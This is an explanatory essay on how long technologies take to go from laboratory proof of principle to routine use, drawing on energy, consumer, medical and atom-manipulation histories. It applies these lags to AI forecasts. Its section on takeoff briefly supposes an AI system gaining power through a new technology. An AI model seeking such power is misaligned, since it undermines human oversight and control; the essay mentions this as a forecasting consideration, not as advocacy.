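# How long technologies take to go from laboratory proof of principle to routine use, and what this implies for AI forecasts

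## What counts as proof of principle, and what counts as routine capability?

Most technologies first work in a laboratory or workshop, for their inventors. Other people can depend on them only later, after anything from a few years to most of a century. Energy economists measure this delay to learn how soon an invention might cut emissions, and engineers track it to avoid building a spacecraft around a part that is not ready. The delay also matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Many forecasters start from a demonstration, such as a robot doing a household task once on camera, and estimate when the same thing will be ordinary. Others estimate how fast a very capable AI could bring new physical technologies into use.

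Any measurement of the delay needs a start date and an end date, and the history of a technology usually offers several of each.

### Four dates in the history of the solar cell

The earliest possible date for proof of principle is when somebody first observes the underlying effect. In 1877 William Adams and Richard Day pushed heated platinum contacts into the ends of small selenium cylinders and found that light alone could start a current. PVEducation, a teaching site on solar cells, counts their experiment as the first demonstration of the photovoltaic effect (light producing a voltage) in an entirely solid device, though Adams and Day thought the light was making the selenium crystallise. Some histories start earlier. SPIE's *Gerald Pearson*, a profile of one of the inventors of the modern cell, goes back to 1839, when the French physicist Edmond Becquerel measured a small voltage between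 platinum electrodes in an illuminated acid solution. The historian John Perlin rejects that date in an interview in CleanTechnica's *Photovoltaic Dreaming 1875–1905* (2014), arguing that Becquerel had found a photochemical effect in a liquid, while almost every installed panel uses the solid-state effect that Adams and Day found.

*Proof of principle* is the first demonstration, usually in a laboratory, that an effect or method works at all. For the solar cell, this could be dated to 1877 or to 1883, when the American inventor Charles Fritts put gold leaf on selenium and made a cell with an efficiency below 1%. Accounts of solar power more often date it to 1954, when Daryl Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, showed a silicon cell that turned 6% of the incoming light into electricity. Selenium cells had converted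 only tenths of 1%, and Smithsonian Magazine calls the Bell cell the first practical one for this reason. The right date depends on whether one wants proof that light can drive a current through a solid or that sunlight can supply useful power.

A technology is a *routine capability* when trained users other than its inventors can get the result reliably, at a known cost, whenever they need it. Bell's use of a silicon module to power telephone lines in Georgia in 1955 doesn't qualify, because Bell invented the cell. In March 1958 Vanguard 1 became the first spacecraft to use solar panels, according to *Milestone-Nomination:First Practical Photovoltaic Solar Cell*, a page on the engineering history wiki ETHW. That date is defensible for satellite builders, who have few other sources of power and can pay a high price, but it is far too early for householders. *How long does innovation and commercialisation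 in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) dates the market introduction of grid-connected solar power to 1991, when Germany began a programme to put panels on 1,000 roofs. Even then, grants covered 70% of the cost. Routine capability therefore came either 4 or 37 years after the 1954 Bell cell, depending on who the users were and what they could afford.

The last date marks wide use. Gross and colleagues put it at 2009 for Germany, when solar capacity there first passed a fifth of its later peak. Worldwide, solar power generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 9% of total electricity demand of 31,779 terawatt-hours, according to figures from the think tank Ember reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026).

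The *capability lag* is the time from proof of principle to routine capability. The *adoption lag* is the time from routine capability, or first sale, to widespread use. With the German dates, solar power had a capability lag of 37 years and an adoption lag of 18. Neither lag includes the 77 years between Adams and Day's experiment and the Bell cell, so someone who counts from the discovery of the effect will report a total delay of 132 years rather than 55.

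### Which lag an AI forecast needs

A forecast of when a robot will be able to clean an unfamiliar kitchen as dependably as a paid cleaner is about capability, and sales figures have little bearing on it. A forecast of how many cleaners will lose their jobs must also include the adoption lag, because hotels and households have to find the money, buy the robots and change how they work. Leaving out that lag would make the job losses seem closer than they are. It is also a mistake to add decades of slow sales to a forecast of what a machine can do.

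The distinction matters most in arguments about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with large effects on the world. If the worry is that an AI system could gain power through some new technology, only the capability lag counts, because the system has to be able to use the technology but doesn't need it to be widely adopted. If the claim is that AI will make the whole economy grow explosively, both lags count, since growth comes from wide use. For a few dangers, a single success would do the harm, so neither lag counts and the date to forecast is the proof of principle.

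### How far the choice of dates can move the answer

Danish wind power is a good test because researchers have dated it in several ways. In *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, Bento and Wilson (2016) studied sixteen energy technologies, each in the market where it first sold. They measured the *formative phase*, the early period when people try out a technology and begin to sell it, before its market grows quickly. The literature had defined this period only loosely, so they collected several ways to date its start and end. The phase might start with the first significant prototype, the first commercial use, or the first product in a continuing series. It might end when 2.5% of potential adopters have adopted the technology, when the technology reaches a tenth of its eventual numbers or unit size, when the number of manufacturers peaks, or in the year when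 its cost falls fastest.

To compare technologies, Bento and Wilson prefer the start of series production and the 2.5% mark. They also report the longest span their indicators allow. Gross and colleagues instead start with a 200-kilowatt turbine that the engineer Johannes Juul completed at Gedser in 1957, and stop when Danish wind capacity reached 20% of its peak.

| Start | End | Years | Source |
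|---|---|---|---|
| 1977, first turbine made in series | 1992, 2.5% of the potential market | 15 | Bento and Wilson, preferred dates |
| 1957, Gedser turbine | 1997, 20% of peak capacity | 40 | Gross and colleagues |
| 1887, first turbine | 2002, steepest fall in cost | 115 | Bento and Wilson, longest span |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 15-year figure starts when turbines were already in series production, so it mostly measures adoption. Someone who applied it to a device that had just worked for the first time in a laboratory would expect routine use far too soon. The 115-year figure starts nine decades before that series production and ends with a fall in price, which is little evidence of when the turbines became dependable.

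The best estimate of the capability lag is 22 years, a span that falls within the 40 years. It runs from Juul's Gedser turbine of 1957 to the first commercial turbine in Denmark, which Gross and colleagues date to 1979. They treat the Gedser turbine as in effect the prototype for the turbines of the 1970s, and Bento and Wilson also trace the dominant design to it. As late as 1975, NASA, the US space agency, refurbished it to take measurements for the American wind programme. But the 22-year estimate depends on the judgement that the relevant proof of principle was the turbine of 1957 and not the one of 1887.

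End dates also pose a problem because they depend on hindsight. Gross and colleagues used 5.3 gigawatts, the 2017 figure, as the peak for Danish wind power. If Denmark goes on adding turbines, the peak and the 20% mark rise, and the date of "widespread" use moves from 1997 to a later year. Bento and Wilson warn that their work cannot be used for prospective analysis, because some of their measures apply only to completed histories. Their durations can still inform a forecast, but a forecaster cannot use the same thresholds to tell how far along a young technology is.

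### The technology readiness scale

Engineers rate unfinished technologies by *technology readiness levels* (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA began to develop in the 1970s. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, level 1 means researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. At level 3, analysis and experiment have shown that the critical function works. At level 4, components have been tested in a laboratory, and at level 7, a prototype has been tested in its operating environment. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9, it has operated successfully on an actual mission.

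Proof of principle is level 3 on NASA's technology readiness scale. No level matches routine capability. Level 9 comes closest, but one successful mission by the team that built the equipment can satisfy it, whereas routine capability requires other people to succeed repeatedly at a cost they can predict. A technology's level also depends on its use. By NASA's definition, solar cells reached level 9 as a power source for spacecraft with Vanguard 1, 33 years before the German roofs programme.

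The scale leaves out much of what decides whether a technology spreads. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, promotes readiness assessments, but its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* explains that they do not judge whether a system can meet its goals for cost, schedule or performance, and that manufacturing has a separate ten-level scale. The scale also omits demand, which is why the International Energy Agency (IEA) extended it. In the IEA's *Innovation Gaps*, level 9 is commercial operation, level 10 is integration at scale and level 11 is predictable growth. The same level can also mean different things on different scales. In the National Academies' *The Power of Change* (2016), an American study of clean electricity, level 9 means wide-scale commercial deployment. Solar cells could have counted as level 9 in 1958 on NASA's version but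 only about half a century later on this one, so "at TRL 9" tells readers little unless they know which scale is meant.

A more serious problem for forecasting is that the scale gives no guidance on how likely a technology is to advance further, which is one of the published criticisms Tomaschek (2016) collected. A device at level 4 may reach level 9 in three years, or never. Estimating the odds requires looking at what happened to other technologies.

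### Base rates, reference classes and censored cases

The capability lag can end without the adoption lag ever ending. IEA analysts track 640 energy technologies and update each one's level every year. *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (IEA, 2026) reports that about 115 of them are commercially available but have not been deployed, and almost 80 of these reached level 9 more than five years ago. Of the technologies already at level 9 in 2020, only 20% have since moved to a higher level.

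That 20% is a *base rate*, meaning how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases. The set is the *reference class*, here the tracked energy technologies that were commercially available in 2020. Choosing a reference class takes judgement. Gross and colleagues considered whether the car was a replacement for the horse or an entirely new product, and classed it as new. The label matters because, in their sample, new products took a median of 35.5 years from invention to widespread use, while replacements took 27.

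A *censored case* is a technology that has not yet reached the end point, so we know only its minimum lag. LED lighting was a censored case when Gross and colleagues wrote. They date its invention to 1992, and in 2016 LEDs still made up just 0.6% of the lighting in British homes. Their table gives a lag of 24 years, with a note that the technology has yet to reach widespread use. The true lag was longer by an unknown amount. Averaging this figure with the lags of finished cases makes technologies look faster than they are. Leaving out unfinished cases tends to do the same, because slow technologies are the most likely to be unfinished. Statisticians have methods that treat such figures as minimums rather than full lags.

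A forecaster has good reason to consult such figures before studying a new technology closely, a habit often called taking the outside view. Most of the close detail comes from the developers, who can describe the obstacles they know about and have plans for. Past lags also reflect obstacles that nobody had planned for. Gross and colleagues examined, among other cases, combined-cycle gas turbines, which use the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. The first large ones were sold in Japan and France in 1970. A European restriction on generating power from gas, which ran from 1975 to 1990, helped keep these plants out of Britain until the 1990s, and nobody could have predicted it in 1970 by studying the design.

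People who know a technology well can also be too pessimistic about it. Scientific American's *Solar Cells Only Good for Rural Phone Systems* reprints a June 1954 report on the new Bell solar cell. Bell's scientists believed they could raise its efficiency from 6% to 10%, and the company expected it to serve small uses such as rural telephones. The magazine thought it unlikely to replace large power plants, since a 30,000-kilowatt installation would cover some 100 acres. Solar cells were used for rural telephones the following year, and the doubts about large-scale use looked right for decades. Nobody in 1954 could have predicted from past lags that solar power would one day supply 9% of the world's electricity, but those lags could have been evidence that the first few years of a new power source are a poor guide to its eventual use.

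A forecast should start from a base rate and then adjust for the details of the case. Suppose a company has just begun to sell a heat-storage system for buildings and plans on wide deployment within five years. The IEA's figures suggest starting from a chance of at most one in five, because they count any further progress, not just wide deployment. Binding orders for several years of output would justify a higher estimate, because the IEA's analysts regard dependable demand, in the form of purchase contracts, as the key factor at this stage. The estimate should be lower if sales depend on landlords paying for savings that go to their tenants. The claim that AI will bring technologies into use much faster than in the past is also an argument for adjusting the base rate, and its strength depends on which causes of past delays AI could remove.

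## How long have the lags been in systematic historical studies?

Researchers have measured the delay between invention and use for energy technologies, consumer goods, industrial products and medical treatments. Their averages range from 7 to 75 years. Much of that spread comes from the choice of start and end dates, and some from which technologies the studies include.

### From the first laboratory test to widespread use

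Gross and colleagues measured how long technologies took to get from the laboratory to the mass market. They searched the literature for innovations with good enough records and ended up with thirteen: four ways of generating electricity (gas turbines, wind, nuclear and solar power) and nine other products, including the car, the cash machine, the mobile phone and the LED light. They counted from the year someone first tested the technology at laboratory scale, anywhere in the world, to the year it reached 20% of its peak use or capacity in an important early market, such as Denmark for wind power.

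The median lag across the 13 technologies was 32 years. The LCD television was quickest at 20 years and the car was slowest at 69. The median was 43 years for the four electricity technologies and 27 for the nine other products. Gross and colleagues point out that power stations last for decades, so utilities seldom need to replace one, and that manufacturers need time to scale generating equipment up to large units. They don't claim to know why electricity was slower.

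They also split each history into two stages, before and after the first commercial sale or, for power plants, the first commercial unit to supply the grid. The median for each stage was 18 years. The first stage, the closest thing in the study to a capability lag, ranged from 5 years for LCD televisions and compact fluorescent bulbs to 37 years for solar power. Technologies that reached the market quickly didn't always spread quickly. Compact fluorescent bulbs took another 27 years to become widespread in Britain, while video recorders took 19 years to reach British shops and only 8 more to become common.

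The 69 years for the car surprised the researchers, but most of that length comes from the end date. They count from 1885, when the first vehicle with a combustion engine appeared, to 1954, when the number of cars on American roads reached a fifth of its 2014 level of 258 million. They date the start of the American market to Ford's Model T of 1908, and Americans took to the car quickly after that. But the number on the road kept rising for the rest of the century as the population grew and incomes rose. The figure therefore reflects the growth of the American economy much more than the date when cars became dependable.

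Marketing researchers have found a longer first stage. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, studied 30 consumer and industrial products that went on sale in the United States over about 150 years. The products, which included sewing machines, heat pumps, antibiotics and CD players, all created successful and entirely new markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*. On average, 30 years passed between invention and first sale, and another 14 before sales took off, as Bento and Wilson report in their review of earlier work.

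Thirty years is well above the median of 18 that Gross and colleagues found for the same stage. The mean for their thirteen technologies is 17 years, so the gap doesn't come from comparing a mean with a median. A more likely reason is that Agarwal and Bayus looked only at products that opened new markets, which tend to take longer than replacements for products people already own. Their sample may also contain more old inventions, and two teams can easily choose different years for the same invention.

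The 14 years between first sale and take-off are only partly an adoption lag. Agarwal and Bayus argue that early sales are low because the first versions of a product are primitive, and that sales take off once new firms enter the market and quality improves. If they are right, many early buyers had a product that didn't yet work well, and routine capability in their sample arrived somewhere between 30 and 44 years after invention.

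### Later start dates and larger systems

Bento and Wilson report a shorter average because they start counting only at series production. By their preferred dates, the formative phase of sixteen energy technologies lasted 22 years on average. Without the stationary steam engine, a very old technology that took 85 years, the average falls below 18.

With the earliest possible start and the latest possible end, the mean rises to 75 years. The dates are most uncertain for old technologies. For the steam engine, one indicator puts the end of the formative phase in 1727 and another in 1880. For electric bicycles, the start date is uncertain. Inventors built them in the 1890s, but series production began in China almost a century later, so the formative phase lasted either 35 or 114 years.

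Five technologies appear in both energy studies, which makes it possible to see how much the definitions matter.

| Technology | Bento and Wilson, preferred dates (years) | Gross and colleagues (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 23 | 69 |
| Wind power | 15 | 40 |
| Nuclear power | 13 | 39 |
| Compact fluorescent bulbs | 20 | 32 |
| Mobile phones | 14 | 29 |

On average, the figures in the second column are about two and a half times those in the first. The order also changes, with compact fluorescent bulbs slower than wind and nuclear power on one measure and faster on the other. Some of these differences may arise because the two teams studied different countries. Gross and colleagues used France for nuclear power and Britain for the bulbs, but for cars and wind power both teams used the same country.

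Estimates are longer still for whole energy systems. Gross and colleagues cite earlier work which found that clusters of related energy technologies took 80 to 130 years to dominate the world market. Other researchers dispute that such changes have to be slow. The energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool, for example, has pointed to the rapid spread of nuclear power in France and of better cooking stoves in rural China. Arnulf Grubler and colleagues replied that the quick cases mostly involved technologies that replaced an older one, were already used elsewhere, or gave their buyers obvious benefits.

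Both positions could be correct, because a country can install a technology quickly once others have spent decades making it work. The French nuclear programme had a short adoption lag, but citing it as proof that new technologies can arrive quickly leaves out the capability lag. By Gross and colleagues' dates, 18 years passed between the invention of nuclear power and the first commercial French reactor.

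### From academic findings to industrial products

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, found an average lag of only about 7 years between an academic finding and its first commercial use. He asked senior research executives at a random sample of 76 major American firms, in seven industries including drugs, chemicals, metals and oil, about the products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives said that about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. The 7-year average covers only these products and processes.

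Mansfield's method shortens the measured lag in two ways. He defined "recent" research as research from the 15 years before the product came out, so no lag could be longer than 15 years. And when a product depended on several findings, he counted from the last one. A drug that relied on discoveries from 1968 and 1976 and went on sale in 1981 would have a lag of 5 years, even though the first discovery was 13 years old.

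The 15-year limit probably matters less than it seems to. Mansfield compares the result with an earlier study by Gellman, which had no such limit and found an average lag of 7.2 years for innovations from 1953 to 1973. Mansfield cautions that the two data sets differ in many respects, but the averages are close, which suggests that the limit didn't exclude many slow cases.

Counting from the last finding is a more serious limitation, because it means Mansfield measured how long firms took once all the necessary science was available. The 7-year figure is useful and encouraging, but a forecaster can rarely tell whether the newest finding in a field is the last one a product needs. Someone who adds 7 years to the date of a promising result is assuming that no further research is necessary.

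The studies also measure from different starting points. An academic finding may be a new theory, a measurement or an instrument, and the product may not yet have worked even once. In such cases the 7 years include the work of reaching a proof of principle as well as the capability lag, which makes the figure look even shorter next to the 18 and 30 years between invention and first sale. The large firms in Mansfield's sample were mostly bringing out new products in industries they already knew, and few of these can have been as novel as the first car or the first television.

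### Medical research

Medicine has a record of promising results that never led to clinical use, which the industrial studies lack. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, searched six leading basic science journals for articles published between 1979 and 1983 that clearly stated a new promise for treating or preventing disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

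| Stage reached by October 2002 | Number of findings, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one such trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| Used extensively for the licensed purpose | 1 |

After about 20 years, roughly one finding in twenty had become a licensed treatment. Some of the other 96 could still have succeeded later, but the researchers found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one. Most of the losses came early, with nearly three quarters of the findings never reaching a randomised trial. Most of those that did reach one had at least one favourable result.

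These 101 findings were basic science results that the researchers thought might lead to a treatment, so they fall slightly short of proofs of principle for one. A method that had already worked in a few patients would have had better odds. The sample is still a reasonable guide to what happens when researchers announce that a laboratory result will have practical uses, and a forecaster often has little more than such an announcement to go on.

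In a 2008 article in *Science*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and three colleagues traced the history of treatments that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had claimed to be effective. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes the article at length. They found 32 such treatments, according to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a post on a research ethics blog. For each one they searched for the first paper describing how to make or isolate the substance, or the first patent if that came earlier. The median time from that date to the first highly cited clinical article was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases took between 14 and 44 years.

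The 24-year figure includes treatments for which later research contradicted the original claims or found smaller benefits. The median lag was 44 years for these treatments and 17 years for those whose claims held up. The longer lags mostly don't reflect slow development. Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been available for many decades before studies in the 1990s reported that they had implausibly large effects on survival. Nobody had spent those decades trying to turn vitamin E into a life-saving drug, so the 17-year figure is the better estimate of how long a useful treatment takes.

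Even among treatments that held up, the lags ranged from 4 to 50 years. As with the solar cell, the length of the lag also depends on the start date. The median for these treatments rises from 17 years to 22 if the count begins with the first substance in the same class rather than the particular drug that succeeded. Science-Based Medicine gives an example of the same difficulty in cancer research. In 1971 the surgeon Judah Folkman proposed treating tumours by blocking the growth of their blood vessels, and about 30 years passed before patients had a drug that did this. Other researchers had suspected decades before Folkman that tumours depend on new blood vessels, so an earlier start date is also defensible.

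People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. This figure matches the 17 years above only by coincidence. Three studies arrived at the medical figure, but each measured a different part of the process, and one did so by adding together durations from other people's work. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that 17 years is typical.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Sample | Start | End | Result | Failures included? |
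|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 13 energy and consumer technologies | First laboratory test | 20% of peak use | Median 32 years | No |
| Bento and Wilson, preferred dates | 16 energy technologies | First series production | 2.5% of potential adopters | Mean 22 years | No |
| Bento and Wilson, widest dates | The same 16 | Earliest of several indicators | Latest of several indicators | Mean 75 years | No |
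| Agarwal and Bayus | 30 products new to the US market | Invention | First sale, then sales take-off | Mean 30 years, then 14 more | No |
| Mansfield | Products and processes of 76 US firms | Last academic finding needed | First commercial use | Mean 7 years | No |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2003 | 101 promising findings | Publication in 1979–83 | Licensed use by October 2002 | 5 of 101 succeeded | Yes |
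| The 2008 article, in Science-Based Medicine | 32 famous treatments | First description or patent | First highly cited clinical article | Median 24 years, or 17 for claims that held up | Only treatments that became famous first |

For a forecast of when a technology will work dependably, the most relevant lags are those that end at first sale or at convincing evidence of benefit: 18 years for Gross and colleagues' first stage, 30 for Agarwal and Bayus, and 17 for medical treatments that held up. None measures the capability lag exactly. A first sale can come before a product is reliable, as Agarwal and Bayus believe it usually does, or long after some users have a working version, as with solar cells. For a technology that eventually succeeds, a fair central guess would be 15 to 30 years, though many cases are shorter or longer.

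These studies cover only technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, partly because successful ones were better documented and partly because policymakers would recognise them. Bento and Wilson chose technologies that had already reached a mass market, Agarwal and Bayus chose products that had created one, and Mansfield asked firms about things they were already selling or using. A forecaster can use their averages to see how long success took, but not to estimate how often technologies succeed.

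The 2003 medical study shows how much can be missed by looking only at successes. Had the researchers examined only the five licensed treatments, they would have found that each took 23 years or less, but missed the 96 findings that had not led to a licensed treatment. The International Energy Agency's tracking of clean energy technologies also includes stalled cases. A forecast based on any of the other studies needs a separate estimate of the chance of failure.

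The samples are also small. Thirteen technologies are too few to give a precise median, and the researchers picked them because the data existed. Gross and colleagues advise considerable caution about drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. The lags also vary widely. In most of these studies the slowest case took at least three times as long as the quickest, and this spread is at least as important for a forecast as the midpoint.

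### Are the lags getting shorter?

Of the thirteen technologies that Gross and colleagues dated, the seven from before 1960 took a median of 44 years to come into widespread use, and the six later ones took about 26. At first sight, this supports the common belief that technologies now move from laboratory to market faster than they used to.

However, all four electricity technologies are in the older group, so the comparison is partly between power stations and household goods. Among the nine other products, the older ones still took longer, even in the stage before first sale. Cars, cathode-ray televisions and video recorders took between 19 and 26 years to reach the market, while the six later products took between 5 and 13. But the three older products were all new kinds of product, while five of the six later ones replaced something that people already used. The exception is the cash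 machine, which reached the British market in 7 years and is some evidence of a real acceleration, though only a single case.

The sample also favours recent inventions that spread quickly. The data run to about 2016, so a technology from 1988, such as the LCD television, could count as a success only if it had spread within 28 years, while an invention from 1912 had more than a century to qualify. The 20% rule adds to the effect, because many recent products, like Danish wind turbines, may not have peaked yet, and their dates of widespread use could still move later. Gross and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the rule and say that only a larger sample, spread more evenly over time, could confirm the trend.

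Bento and Wilson see no clear trend over time in the formative phases of their sixteen technologies. The shortest were those of catalytic cracking in oil refineries (4 years), jet aircraft (7), coal power (9) and nuclear power (13). Coal power is old, and the other three developed around the Second World War, when military demand was exceptionally strong. More recent technologies were no quicker. Mobile phones took 14 years, compact fluorescent bulbs took 20 and electric bicycles took 35.

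Bento and Wilson note that other researchers disagree with each other. Kohli and colleagues found in 1999 that the time consumer durables spend in development before launch had not shortened, and two studies from 2010 found no acceleration in how products spread. Golder and Tellis found in 1997 that products introduced after the Second World War took less time to reach sales take-off. These results could all be true, because they concern different stages. Firms may have become better at getting a new product from launch to take-off but no faster at making it work in the first place. The two studies of academic research are consistent with that, since the lag was about 7 years both for innovations from 1953 to 1973 and for those from 1975 to 1985.

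The strongest recent case for acceleration concerns a period before any of these lags, between when an invention becomes possible and when it appears. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to estimate the earliest date at which somebody could have built each of 166 inventions. He compared those dates with when the inventions actually appeared and found that the wait has become shorter over time.

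The aeroplane illustrates how the estimates work. Powered flight needed an engine that was light for its power. Such engines arrived around 1880, according to *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a commentary on the study from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, so the earliest feasible date was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later. Most of the inventions in the study could not have come much earlier than they did, and Marginal Revolution concludes that people tend to invent useful things fairly soon after they become possible.

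Nobody can check the date an invention first became possible against a record, because it describes something that could have happened but didn't. If the list of what the invention required is missing an item, the wait looks too long. Marginal Revolution mentions that closer study of supposedly overdue inventions, such as the bicycle, has sometimes turned up a necessary precursor that people had overlooked. If such oversights are more common for older inventions, whose materials and tools we know less about, waits would seem to have shortened over time even if they hadn't. The list of inventions leaves out anything that became possible in, say, 1990 and still doesn't exist, which also makes recent waits look shorter.

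Even if the trend is real, the capability lag may not be shrinking. *Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) describes invention as a search through an enormous number of combinations of parts, materials and natural effects, most of which don't work. A shorter wait suggests that more people are searching, or that they search more efficiently. The wait ends with a first working example, which is where the capability lag begins. Faster searching could lengthen that lag, because inventors who demonstrate an idea as soon as it is barely possible may have to wait for the better materials and cheaper components that routine use requires.

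## Why is building with single atoms still not routine, decades after it was first done?

In September 1989 Donald Eigler, a physicist at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, moved a single atom to a place he had chosen. He used a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which other researchers had been using to take pictures of atoms since the early 1980s. Taking pictures of atoms became routine within about ten years. Building useful things atom by atom is still not routine after 37 years, so it is a censored case. Because both capabilities depend on the same instrument, it is easier to see what held building back.

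### How the microscope images an atom and moves it

A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) has a sharp metal tip, which the operator brings to within a few atomic diameters of a surface that conducts electricity. A small voltage between the tip and the surface makes some electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling. The current falls steeply as the gap widens, by a factor of 100 for each atomic diameter according to Lutz and Gross (2020) in *30 Years of Moving Individual Atoms*. As the tip sweeps across the surface, a feedback circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current constant, and the record of its height is a contour map of the atoms.

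The microscope's tip doesn't need a perfect shape to produce a sharp picture, because nearly all the current flows through whichever atom sticks out furthest. A second point set back by about two atoms carries roughly a millionth as much current, according to *Scanning Tunneling Microscopy*, the Nobel lecture by the microscope's inventors (Binnig and Rohrer, 1986).

To move an atom, the operator lowers the tip until it attracts the atom strongly enough to drag it, moves the tip sideways and then raises it. Eigler used xenon, which clings to metal so weakly that the tip can pull it along easily. But a weakly held atom stays where the operator leaves it only if the surface is very cold, so Eigler's microscope ran at 4 kelvin (four degrees above absolute zero), in a vacuum that kept the surface clean. The microscope's uncontrolled motion was only 2 picometres, about a hundredth of the width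 of an atom.

IBM's *Nanotechnology*, a company history, dates the first controlled move to 28 September 1989. That November, Eigler and his colleague Erhard Schweizer spent 22 hours pulling 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM", each 5 nanometres tall. They published the result in 1990.

### Why imaging became routine quickly

On the night of 16 March 1981, Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, first measured a current that changed with distance in the way tunnelling requires. They produced their first images about three months later. They could not control the exact shape of the microscope's tip, so they kept reshaping it by trial and error until the images became sharper. When they imaged gold, the resolution switched unpredictably between high and low, probably because stray atoms were moving around on the tip. The historian Cyrus Mody's *Instruments of Commerce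 and Knowledge* (2009) describes the only scanning tunnelling microscope in the world in 1981 as homemade and unreliable.

Five years later a firm in Cambridge, England, made the first commercial STM, according to the Science Museum Group's *Scanning Tunnelling Microscope, Cambridge, England, 1986*. A newspaper report from that October, *Microscope pioneers take Nobel Prize*, describes laboratories throughout the world as using the invention. By April 1990, when Eigler and Schweizer's letters appeared in print, two companies were selling table-top models, according to Europhysics News (1990). The capability lag for imaging was therefore between 5 and 9 years. The higher figure is safer, since a sale doesn't prove that the buyer could get good images. There are now thousands of STMs and related microscopes. High-school students have built STMs from Lego, and chip manufacturers use a related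 instrument in their factories.

Mody's history suggests two reasons for this speed. The first is that the inventors wanted others to copy their microscope. Binnig and Rohrer needed outside interest to convince IBM's managers that it was worth developing, so they persuaded university colleagues to build their own, and Binnig travelled between groups to help get the instruments running.

Second, many users settled for an easier task. Vacuum chambers were large, expensive and slow to work with. Several university groups did not need the pristine surfaces that a vacuum protects, so they built cheaper microscopes that worked in air or under water. Many users also moved to the atomic force microscope, which traces a surface with a tiny flexible arm. It usually cannot show single atoms, but it works on materials that don't conduct electricity. An easier version of the task is much harder to find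 for anyone who wants every atom in the right place.

### What researchers have built since 1990

The structures that followed the IBM letters were ingenious and very small. *An atomic switch realized with the scanning tunnelling microscope* (1991) describes a switch whose only moving part was one xenon atom, which voltage pulses sent back and forth between the tip and a nickel surface. In 1993 Eigler's group arranged metal atoms into a "quantum corral", an enclosure that confines electrons so that they form a standing wave. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used an STM to carry out every step of a chemical reaction that joins two molecules. In 2012 an IBM team reported a memory bit made of 12 iron atoms that could be flipped by a pulse of current from the tip. In 2019 researchers made a ring of 18 carbon atoms by knocking groups of atoms off a larger molecule, which settled a long debate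 about how the bonds in such a ring are arranged.

Moving atoms on a cold surface is arguably already routine for physicists who need only one example of a structure to study and can spend a week building it. Lutz and Gross describe the STM as the workhorse of research at this scale. A manufacturer would need many copies that survive outside the microscope.

Most of these structures also lie flat on a metal surface, which is a poor base for an electronic device because metal conducts. A durable structure would need strong chemical bonds, in which atoms share electrons. These bonds are much harder to make and break with a tip than the weak attraction that holds xenon to nickel.

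### Cold, unreliable tips, slow work and sticking

Extreme cold is needed partly because the atoms used are weakly held. IBM dates the first dragging at room temperature to 1996, so cold isn't strictly necessary. But an atom that stays in place on a warm surface is also harder to drag, so the operator has to bring the tip closer and pull harder. The tip is then more likely to change shape, and something else on the surface is more likely to move.

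The microscope tip remained a problem long after imaging became routine. Operators often restore a bad tip by touching it to the surface, which leaves an unknown arrangement of atoms at its end. An operator who is only taking images can see from the result that the tip is poor and try again. During construction, the end of the tip takes part in the chemistry, so an unknown arrangement makes the reaction unpredictable, and a failed attempt can spoil the work already done. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, still called control of the atoms on both sides of the gap between tip and surface a longstanding challenge.

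Construction is also slow because a tip moves only one atom at a time. Eigler and Schweizer averaged about 38 minutes per atom. At that rate, placing a million silicon atoms, enough for a cube only about 27 nanometres across, would take 72 years. Working a hundred times faster, it would still take most of a year. A tip also images a surface one point at a time, but one picture of a small area is often all the user needs.

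Finally, atoms and molecules stick to the tool. A tool that holds a fragment firmly enough to carry it may not release it at the destination. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moved carbon molecules on silicon, has said he lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip.

### The attempts at mechanosynthesis that stalled

*Mechanosynthesis* means making chemical bonds by mechanically bringing two reactive molecules together at a chosen point, instead of letting them meet at random in a liquid or gas. The engineer Eric Drexler made a detailed case for it in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. He envisaged devices that would each perform more than a million operations a second, and systems of these devices that could assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

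The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in a published exchange in 2003 that this was impossible, because a tool would need too many "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and the fingers would be too sticky to release what they held. Drexler replied that the proposal needed no fingers, only reactive groups held in the right position, and that the geometry would determine which bonds formed. Neither could point to an experiment that settled the question.

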